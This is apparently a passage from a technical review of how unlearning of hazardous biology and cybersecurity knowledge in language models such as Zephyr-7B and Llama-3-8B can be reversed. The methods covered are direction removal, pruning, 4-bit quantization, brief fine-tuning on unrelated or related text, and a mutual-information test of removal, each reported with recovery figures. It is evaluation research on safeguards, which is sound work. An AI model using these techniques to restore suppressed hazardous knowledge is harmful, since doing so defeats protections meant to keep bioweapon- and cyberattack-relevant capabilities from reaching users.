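| DPO refusal baseline | 27.9% | 50.7% | 0.62 | 49.7% → 46.7% |

The RMU model now matched the original model's score of 64.4% and lost no general ability. Its unlearning had seemed deeper only because the earlier attack was limited.

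RMU is easy to attack this way because its training objective specifies the direction to remove. Removing the directions at the three layers that RMU changes recovered all the knowledge, and removing only the one at layer 7 gave 56.7% accuracy. NPO and DPO don't specify a direction, and they change the whole model. On those models, removing the direction at a single layer raised accuracy to 38% at most, so the attack had to remove directions at every layer.

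The attack lowered the MMLU scores of the NPO and DPO models by 6.5 and 3.0 points, so the removed directions also carried something the models needed. A damaged model answers fewer biology questions correctly whatever it knows, so the lower figures for NPO and DPO do not show that more knowledge is gone. The damage was worse in a version of Zephyr that had unlearned cybersecurity with NPO. When Łucki and colleagues removed a direction at every layer, its MMLU score fell to 25.6%, the level of guessing. When they removed one direction at layer 15 only, MMLU stayed at 55.4% and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose slightly, from 32.7% to 35.0%. For RMU, the attack again recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, raising the cybersecurity score from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

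### Attacking without the original model

This attack needs the original model, and someone who has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned version. That matters for judging the threat from real attackers, but not for judging whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

The objection is also only partly true. Łucki and colleagues repeated the attack using the unlearned model alone. They compared its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text, either from Wikipedia or from MMLU questions, and removed the difference. The RMU model reached 52.5% with Wikipedia text and 54.6% with MMLU questions, for recovery fractions of 0.66 and 0.72. The NPO model scored higher with Wikipedia text (49.4%) than it had with the original model's activations.

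This version is less precise because the difference between hazardous and harmless text includes both the effect of unlearning and everything else that distinguishes a question about viruses from an encyclopedia article. Removing that difference probably also removes some ordinary knowledge of biology, and the RMU model's MMLU score fell to between 52% and 54%. An attacker who has the unlearned model but not the original can still expect to recover about two thirds of what RMU suppressed.

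### A replication on six versions of Llama-3-8B

All these results come from one base model. In a later replication, a researcher applied the attack to six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with hazardous biology unlearned by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Before | After | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
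| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

IDK-AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions on the forget set. The attack also worked on a hardened variant of RMU (61%), but produced no confirmed recovery for gradient difference or a hardened variant of NPO.

The replication had controls that make the RMU result more convincing. Any change to the activations might shift a model's answers, so the researcher also removed random directions and a direction computed in the same way from other text. Neither restored a significant amount of accuracy, so the recovery depends on removing the right direction. MMLU scores also stayed flat after the real attack.

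The other two rows are harder to interpret. The NPO model responded to every prompt with incoherent text, so its 64% may reflect a shift in the probabilities of the answer letters more than usable knowledge. For every method except the two forms of RMU, the researcher tried 16 configurations of the attack and reported the best, which favours the attack. The low figure for IDK-AP could mean that this method removed more knowledge or that its effect does not lie along one direction, and orthogonalization cannot distinguish between these explanations.

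The replication also tested whether unlearning hides knowledge by making the model refuse. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, so under this theory, removing that direction should bring the knowledge back. The researcher could isolate a clean refusal direction in only one of the six models, the hardened RMU variant. Removing it cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its accuracy on WMDP-Bio did not improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

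In that model, then, refusal and unlearning are separate mechanisms, and an attacker who disables one still faces the other. Whether this holds for the other five models is untested, because some had largely stopped refusing harmful requests after unlearning and others wrote such poor text that refusals could not be measured. RMU and NPO still resemble refusal training in that they hide knowledge, but they may hide it in different ways.

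### Set-difference pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller. Set-difference pruning finds the weights that matter for only one kind of text and sets those to zero.

Łucki and colleagues scored the weights of each unlearned model twice, once on the hazardous text in the WMDP forget set and once on MMLU questions. The score, called SNIP, multiplies a weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. They then deleted the weights that scored high on the forget set but not on MMLU. The procedure does not need the original model.

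One would expect this to destroy hazardous knowledge, because it deletes exactly the weights that matter for hazardous text and little else. In fact it restored that knowledge:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Weights deleted | WMDP-Bio after pruning | Recovery fraction | MMLU after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 54.0% | 0.70 | 56.5% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 40.4% | 0.31 | 50.0% |
| DPO refusal baseline | 2.4% | 50.4% | 0.62 | 50.4% |

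This happens because the scores come from a model that has already unlearned. There, the weights with the most influence on hazardous text include those that suppress the answer. Suppose that, on a question about a virus, one weight adds 2 to the score of the correct letter because it carries the relevant biology, and another subtracts 3 because unlearning has made it suppress the answer. The correct letter ends up at −1, and the model picks another letter.

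The block strongly affects hazardous text but not other text, so it stays on the deletion list. The weight that carries the biology also helps the model answer ordinary biology questions in MMLU, so the second score removes it from the list. The attacker deletes only the block, and the correct letter's score rises to 2.

The example also suggests why pruning recovered less from RMU than orthogonalization did. Setting a weight to zero does not restore its value from before unlearning. Some knowledge may also depend on weights that matter only for hazardous topics, and pruning deletes those along with the blocks.

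RMU is again the method most easily undone by a small, targeted change. Less than 1% of the weights accounted for 70% of the lost accuracy. The contrast between methods was sharper on the cybersecurity questions, where pruning raised the RMU model from 27.7% to 41.8%, close to the original's 42.6%, but barely moved the NPO model (32.7% to 33.1%) or the refusal baseline (33.5% to 33.6%). The gap between the original and unlearned models is much smaller on these questions, so the results are noisier, but a 14-point rise is well beyond noise.

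### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model needs less memory and runs faster. Developers and users routinely quantize models, so they can undo unlearning without intending an attack. Quantization also doesn't require the forget set, the original model or knowledge of the unlearning method.

With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values. In the simplest scheme the values are evenly spaced, and the step between them is the largest weight in a group divided by 8. With 8 bits, the divisor is 128. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, which makes the 4-bit step 0.1 and the 8-bit step 0.00625. Unlearning has changed one of the other weights from 0.32 to 0.34:

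| | Original model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.31875 | 0.3375 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Unlearning methods tend to change weights very little, because larger changes would harm the model's other abilities. When both models are rounded to 8 bits, the unlearned model still differs from the original. Rounding to 4 bits removes the changes to most weights, leaving them equal to those of the rounded original.

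*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of rounding weights on MUSE, a benchmark in which models first learn a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books through fine-tuning and then unlearn them. For unlearning methods that also protect general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as expected from the example. Two other 4-bit schemes, which adjust the rounding to preserve the model's behaviour on sample texts, gave much the same results as simple rounding.

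Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give lower figures for the news articles, 13% at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding. These match the scores for continuing an article word for word, averaged over four methods:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the articles | 58.4 | 34.2 |
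| Never trained on the articles to be forgotten | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Unlearned, average of four methods | 7.8 | 31.5 |

Dividing the last row by 58.4, the original model's score at full precision, gives the 13% and the 54%. But rounding also damages the original model, lowering its score to 34.2. The rounded unlearned models could still recite 92% as much as the rounded original. The middle row provides a baseline, because a model that has never seen an article will match some of its wording by chance. Compared with that baseline, the unlearned models had forgotten too much at full precision, and rounding returned them most of the way to the original.

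On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, *DurableUn* (2026) similarly found that rounding weights to four bits exposed forgotten content while hardly changing accuracy on the retained material. Gradient difference, the method that had produced the most forgetting, was also the most fragile.

The rounding explanation is slightly incomplete, because rounding enlarges some small changes instead of erasing them. Had the weight in the example gone from 0.34 to 0.36, it would have crossed the midpoint at 0.35, and rounding would have enlarged the change from 0.02 to 0.1. With a step of 0.1, a change of 0.02 crosses a midpoint for about one weight in five, so on average the enlarged changes make up for the lost ones. Rounding replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones and adds a good deal of noise.

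Wang and colleagues offer an account of why forgetting suffers more from this noise than other abilities do. Let *L* be the loss that unlearning minimises, *W* the weights and Δ*W* the change that rounding makes to them. For small changes,

$$L(W+\Delta W)\approx L(W)+g^{\top}\Delta W+\tfrac12\,\Delta W^{\top}H\,\Delta W$$

where *g* is the slope of the loss and *H* its curvature. If the curvature is high, the model sits in a narrow valley, and even a small push in the wrong direction raises the loss steeply. When Wang and colleagues plotted the loss around an unlearned model, the valley for forgetting was much narrower than the one for retained knowledge. The same amount of noise can therefore undo the forgetting and leave the rest of the model working.

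### Rounding and hazardous knowledge

A MUSE model learns news articles and novels in a short round of fine-tuning and is scored on reproducing their exact wording. The evidence on WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biology, is much less alarming.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, used several methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rounded the resulting models' weights to 4 bits. The original model's accuracy was 76.3%. Rounding raised accuracy most for gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse. Accuracy rose from 26.0% to 31.0%, a recovery fraction of 0.10, but that model was already so damaged that it scored below chance on MMLU. SimNPO stayed at 25.0%, and NPO fell from 44.3% to 42.3%.

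The paper nevertheless describes a systematic failure in which forgotten knowledge returns, and its introduction mentions gains of 6 to 7 points that do not appear in its results for this test. It also reports that the typical change unlearning made to the weights was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. If rounding simply erased small changes, these models should have recovered almost completely. They did not, which further suggests that the size of the changes only partly explains how much knowledge returns.

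Results on other models and topics vary. The largest gain Sadhu and colleagues report is for SimNPO on cybersecurity with Qwen-3-8B, another open model, where accuracy rose from 27.0% to 40.3%, recovering half of what the model had lost. *KUDA* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that also alters internal activations, and reports that its results on WMDP held after 4-bit and 8-bit rounding.

Sadhu and colleagues did not test RMU, and the results on MUSE conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues rounded the weights of a model that had used RMU to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Its score on questions about the books rose from 0 to 29.3, compared with 59.4 for the original model. However, its score on the material it was supposed to retain also rose, from 0 to 41.8, so rounding reversed general damage to the model and did not restore only its knowledge of the books.

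In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), by contrast, all four of RMU's scores on forgotten material fell after 4-bit rounding, by between 2.7 and 11.2 points. In the same test, one of SimNPO's scores rose from 0 to 71. RMU may hold up better because it concentrates its changes in three layers, so each weight moves further and the noise from rounding is small by comparison. RMU is thus among the methods more resistant to rounding, even though orthogonalization undoes it completely. SimNPO resisted Reisizadeh and colleagues' probe better than RMU did, but it can lose most of its effect when someone rounds the weights to fit the model on a smaller machine.

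## Brief fine-tuning on unrelated data

Fine-tuning can add facts to a model, unlike removing directions, pruning or rounding. If an unlearned model gets better at virology after an attacker fine-tunes it on virology papers, it may have learned the facts from those papers. Unrelated text, such as arithmetic problems, rules this out because it contains no facts about viruses. If a model answers more virology questions correctly after training on arithmetic, it must have kept the facts in its weights.

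Fine-tuning the original model on the same data tests whether the data itself teaches hazardous knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the original Zephyr-7B on six everyday datasets, including maths problems, news articles and film reviews. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 64% before the training and averaged 63% during it, so the datasets taught it no hazardous biology. A model that had never seen hazardous biology would be a stricter control, because the original already knew much of what the data could have taught.

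### Ten texts from the retain set

Łucki and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. They trained each protected version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the biology retain set:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 0.92 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 0.66 |
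| DPO refusal baseline | 27.9% | 57.0% | 0.80 |

MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely.

The retain set excludes the forget set's papers but still consists of biology, so it may contain some answers to WMDP-Bio questions, which border on ordinary biology. Ten texts cannot supply the roughly 400 correct answers that the RMU model gained, but a thousand might supply some of the missing facts. The full recovery with 1,000 examples is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than the partial recovery with ten.

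Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they chose as the dataset with the least information about hazardous biology. They plotted the WikiText results alongside the others but did not state the accuracies, so the figures in the table all come from training on biology.

The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the RMU model was trained on plain text, while the NPO and DPO models were trained on multiple-choice questions with correct answers, the same format as the test. This may have helped the refusal baseline in particular, because it had learned to refuse questions in that format. The training could not have taught either model the right answers about viruses, but it may have made their suppressed knowledge easier to recover.

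### General web text

Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their LLMU and RMU models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages not selected for biology content. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for the models to recover fully.

| Model and method | Original WMDP-Bio | Unlearned | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
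| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions also returned to within a percentage point of the original. The scoring had exaggerated the effect of their prompts, but it matters much less here, because a model that had only started answering, without regaining any knowledge, would score about 25% by guessing.

Doshi and Stickland also had the models unlearn biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles. Three of the four then recovered fully after fine-tuning on OpenWebText, while the RMU version of Zephyr reached 59.9%, compared with 64.6% for the original. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed, because web pages contain plenty of ordinary biology that the models could have relearned. Hazardous virology is much rarer on the web, so its return within 100 steps is hard to explain as relearning.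 They conclude that the two methods teach a model to filter harmful questions and leave the information in place.

### Maths problems on six models

The researcher who replicated orthogonalization on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems unrelated to biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before and after | Recovery fraction | MMLU before and after |
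|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 0.92 | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| Hardened RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 0.61 | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| Hardened NPO | 27.2% → 44.3% | 0.37 | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 0.14 | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 0.59 | 24.9% → 54.7% |

The model unlearned with RMU recovered 92% of its lost accuracy. Łucki and colleagues' experiment found the same share, although here the base model was different and the fine-tuning data contained no biology. The model's MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement cannot explain the gain.

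Gradient difference is harder to interpret, because its MMLU score rose by 30 points while its WMDP-Bio score rose by 28. Before the fine-tuning, this model was guessing on every subject. The maths problems may have restored its general ability to read a question and choose an answer, which would have raised its biology score along with the others. The result therefore cannot show that the method had selectively suppressed hazardous knowledge. Nor does it show that the method removed the knowledge, because school maths could not have supplied enough biology to answer 54% of the questions correctly.

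The model trained with IDK-AP recovered little of the unlearned knowledge, as it had under orthogonalization, so IDK-AP may have removed more knowledge than the other methods. But the model's MMLU score fell by six points during the fine-tuning, and this damage may have hidden some of the recovery.

All these scores come from the probabilities of the four answer letters, which can overstate what a user would get. The researcher read a sample of the explanations the RMU model wrote for answers that orthogonalization had corrected, and only 40% supported the answer. Even for questions the model had answered correctly all along, the share was 63%, so part of the problem lay in the unlearned model. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern. The NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their gains are especially doubtful as evidence of usable knowledge.

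### A wrapper over intact abilities

One explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour and leaves the abilities beneath it intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called this layer a "wrapper" and studied it in small models whose abilities they could control.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had learned to count letters in random strings, mostly the letter *a*. The new task was to count *b* in strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, which the model could solve by counting *a* as before and adding one (the wrapper). After the fine-tuning it no longer gave the right count for *a*, but a simple classifier could still read the number of *a*s from its intermediate layers, and deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made the model better at the old task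 again.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had not previously been trained on twists. Most unlearning studies lack such a control. Two of the fine-tuned models started at the same rate as the control, with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the rate was 44% and 56% in those two, compared with 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 81% and 69%, compared with 44% in the control. The two models improved faster because they had retained some of their earlier training on twists.

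Unlearned language models show similar signs. Pruning less than 1% of the weights restored 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, as expected if a small, separate change blocks the knowledge. Jain and colleagues warn that unrelated training could also remove a wrapper, but their experiments do not test that directly, because they revived the hidden abilities by training on the relevant task. Fine-tuning with larger updates sometimes changed the underlying ability too, so fine-tuning often, but not always, produces a wrapper.

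### A sharp minimum

The wrapper explains why the knowledge survives, but not why training on maths problems should uncover it. A second explanation is that unlearning leaves the model at a sharp minimum, the narrow valley that Wang, Deng and colleagues used to explain the effect of rounding. Almost any further training moves the weights, so it could also undo the forgetting.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, looked for this in a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO. They moved its weights by varying amounts along two random directions and measured its prediction error on the forget set. The error changed sharply close to the unlearned weights. They then repeated the unlearning with a procedure that favours flatter regions. After brief fine-tuning on 60 examples of news, maths problems or film reviews, the flatter model kept more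 of its unlearning than the ordinary NPO model.

This is better evidence than the plot alone, because Fan and colleagues changed the sharpness and the resistance to fine-tuning changed with it. But sharpness cannot be the whole explanation. If any small change to the weights could undo unlearning, rounding them should undo it too. RMU held up well in one rounding test and had mixed results in another, yet fine-tuning on maths problems reversed it more completely than it reversed any other unlearning method in the replication.

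### Training that leads back towards the original

The direction in which the weights move seems to matter as well as the distance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared how unlearning changed the weights of an NPO model with how later fine-tuning on an ordinary task changed them. The cosine of the angle between two changes is 1 if their directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it was −0.41, so the fine-tuning partly reversed the weight change made by unlearning. With billions of weights, two random directions would have a cosine very close to 0.

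Fine-tuning on unrelated data may restore unlearned knowledge because unlearning also makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Doshi and Stickland measured perplexity on OpenWebText, which is lower when a model predicts text better. RMU raised it from 7.9 to 8.5 for Zephyr and from 13.6 to 16.5 for Llama. Training on ordinary text favors changes that repair this damage, and some of these may also reverse the unlearning, though the perplexity measurements do not prove it.

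Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the reversal through the model's activations. They broke the activations of Llama-3.1-8B down into components, ordered by how much each varies across the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and unlearning changed mainly those. Further training then reversed these changes far more readily than changes to the minor components. Using a linear approximation of training, they derive the share of the change in component *k* that *T* steps of relearning reverse:

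$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Here σ<sub>k</sub>² is the variance of the component and *c* is a positive constant. If *c*σ<sub>k</sub>²*T* equals 3 for a dominant component, training has reversed 95% of the change. For a component with one hundredth of the variance, the value is 0.03 and training has reversed only 3% of the change.

The formula assumes that the new training text has the same dominant components as the forget set. This is safe to assume for Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which trained on text from the unlearned domain. It is less certain for maths problems, but Xiao and colleagues describe the dominant components as widely shared across samples. If these components are also shared across subjects, training on unrelated text could reverse most of what unlearning changed.

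### Unrelated topics in a similar form

Text on an unrelated topic can still resemble the forget set in form. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on TOFU in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made models unlearn ten of its invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of training data. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the test questions.

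Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other authors consistently recovered more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions recovered names within a few training steps, while questions about the same authors recovered none even with long training. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names themselves, so the model could produce a name once training restored the phrase.

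This finding conflicts with *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that reports stronger recovery when the fine-tuning text overlaps more with the forget set. Yoon and colleagues point out that the datasets in *BLUR* differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, fine-tuning on meaningless Latin filler restored its answers about as well as fine-tuning on passages about him. The study measured recovery by how closely the wording of the answers matched the original model's, a score that can also improve when a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again.

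The form of the fine-tuning data may explain part of the recovery in Łucki and colleagues' NPO and DPO models, which were trained on multiple-choice questions. It explains less of the recovery in their RMU model, which was trained on maths word problems. Like other results on TOFU, the finding about form may not carry over to knowledge acquired in pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains mathematically how related text revives unlearned knowledge, but its assumptions do not hold for knowledge acquired in pretraining.

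### Undoing unlearning by accident

This kind of training can happen without an attacker. Companies routinely fine-tune models to sort news articles, judge the tone of reviews or solve maths problems, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested these uses. They trained each model until its performance on the new task levelled off, as an ordinary customer would. The RMU version of Zephyr scored 32% on WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning and averaged 58% to 59% over three points in the training, with each of the six datasets. The NPO version rose only from 48% to about 53%, but it had forgotten less to begin with.

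The customer would have had no reason to notice. The RMU model averaged 82.4% accuracy on the six tasks it was trained for, against 82.5% for the original model after the same training. Only a test of hazardous knowledge would have revealed the difference, and a company that sorts news articles is unlikely to run one.

Copyrighted text can return in the same way. On the news articles in MUSE, unlearning with NPO reduced a model's score for word-for-word reproduction from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, then raised the score to 57.3.

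A provider that offers fine-tuning could try to reject dangerous training data, but a filter for biology would let all these datasets through. Yoon and colleagues note that a provider also can't reject everything that resembles the forget set in form without turning away ordinary customers. Repeating the unlearning after each customer's training, as Li and colleagues intended for RMU, avoids the problem as long as the provider keeps control of the weights. Otherwise, the provider has to test every customised copy for hazardous knowledge, because a low score before the customer's training is weak evidence of a low score afterwards.

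## Fine-tuning on related facts, and telling recall from relearning

An attacker who wants a model's knowledge of virology would normally train it on virology texts. Those texts may teach the model the missing facts, so we cannot tell from a higher score alone whether the model recalled the facts or relearned them.

### Speed as evidence

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B on five texts from the forget set and restored 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. In the best runs, the same training brought the DPO refusal baseline to 57.3% accuracy on WMDP-Bio (recovery fraction 0.81) and NPO to 47.4% (0.51). The researchers accept that any model can relearn a subject with enough training, and base their argument on how quickly the knowledge returned.

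Their other experiment supports this view. Ten texts from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous papers, worked almost as well as the five hazardous texts on RMU and the refusal baseline. The hazardous content therefore seems to have mattered little, although the comparison is loose because the retain-set experiment used twice as many texts.

Researchers often judge unlearning by how quickly fine-tuning reverses it. Che and colleagues undid unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) rates unlearning methods by how slowly a model relearns the forgotten data. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 50 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast unless we know how long a model that never had the knowledge would take to learn it. A developer can also slow down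 fine-tuning without removing any knowledge from the model.

Relearning can be slow even while the knowledge is still there. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them until they stopped using some of its rules, and then trained them on the original grammar again. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took. This slowdown began while a simple classifier could still read the deleted rules from the activations almost perfectly. The networks even relearned the lowest level of rules more slowly than new networks learned it, because the training first had to undo the suppression.

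### Targeted relearning attacks

Another approach is to train on texts that are related to the missing knowledge but do not contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set.

In one experiment, researchers made Llama-2-7B unlearn the Harry Potter books, then trained it on parts of the forget set after removing every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could then produce the name "Hermione Granger" again. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, training the model on questions about one of an author's books restored its ability to name another book by that author. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

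Hu and colleagues chose 15 WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from public articles. They made sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question. Zephyr-7B answered 70 questions without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO lowered the average to between 1.0 and 1.7, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2.

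Some of this gain must be restored fluency, because the unlearned models wrote gibberish. Multiple-choice accuracy is less affected by fluency, and Hu and colleagues measured it for the gradient ascent model after training on different texts:

| Training text | Accuracy on WMDP questions |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General background in German | 43.8% |
| General background in English | 47.8% |

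The German text worked nearly as well as the English, so the subject of the text mattered more than its wording. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite for the names of invented authors. These results do not exclude relearning, because a model can learn something useful from a text that doesn't directly answer a question. For example, a general paragraph about a family of viruses may help the model rule out two of four choices.

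The same attack on RMU raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the original model, a recovery fraction of 0.83. The score for written answers rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, because most answers were still a single repeated token. Hu and colleagues then set the weights of the corrupted layer to zero before fine-tuning. The written score reached 4.8, but accuracy reached only 40.3%. An attacker who knows which layer RMU changed can therefore get much better text, but with lower multiple-choice accuracy.

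Hu and colleagues use a simpler experiment to explain why training on related text works. They had Llama-2-7B memorise strings of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn them. The attack trained the model on the same strings, cut off at "Anthony". After 17 training steps, the model again produced the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the memorised strings, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. "Mark" was not in the attack's training text, so the model must have kept the association.

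The attack thus works best when the training facts and the missing facts are closely linked. Outside artificial examples, such facts are also the easiest for a model to infer from each other. A test that distinguishes recall from relearning therefore needs facts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger built such a test, starting from a definition of removal. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model in that world and made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact, that model's weights differ only through the randomness of training from those of a model that went through the same process in the real world, and nobody could work out from the weights which world either model came from.

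Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after the initial training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally likely answers it lies between 0 and 1 bit. If someone could read the right year from the weights 75% of the time, the weights would hold at least 0.19 bits about it. A model that answers the question at chance may still hold a full bit if another way of using its weights always gives the right year.

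The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago, and an unlearning method shouldn't have to remove that general knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, which would require training many models on alternative versions of history. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack in four steps:

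1. Choose facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn the facts in both sets.
3. Give the attacker the unlearned model and the facts in T, and let the attacker train the model on them.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on V.

T contains no information about V, so high accuracy on V means the facts in V were still in the weights. The attack can succeed because the model unlearned both sets in the same way, and training that makes T accessible again tends to do the same for V. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers some support from networks trained on logical clauses. When researchers fine-tuned these networks on clauses unrelated to an erased one, the weights consistently moved parallel to the change made by erasure, which random drift would not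 explain well.

Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

$$U^{*}=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The best unlearning method, *U*\*, is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the strongest possible attack, averaged over ways of dividing the facts. Deeb and Roger tried only one attack, fine-tuning.

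They ran most of the test on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Content | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events of the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects, grouped to limit overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

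In each case T had 628 facts and V had 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and "random incorrect answer", which trains the model on statements containing wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%.

The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, while the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions. If anything, this mismatch made the attack harder. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning usually needs fewer examples when they have the same format as the text used for unlearning.

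### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger report their results as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

Both models receive the same training because practice on T may make any model better at this kind of question. Unlike the recovery fraction, the recovery rate does not subtract the unlearned model's accuracy before the attack. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining, and the attack raises the unlearned model from 30% to 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. With the retrained original as the reference, the recovery fraction is (62 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 80%.

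For all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%. The unlearned models ended up close to the original, but this rate does not mean that the attack restored 88% of the lost accuracy. Each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. Deeb and Roger reported the best result from several training settings, which is appropriate for testing what an attacker could achieve.

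To test whether the methods failed because they also had to protect the model's other abilities, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%. The attack still recovered most of the dates in the Years dataset.

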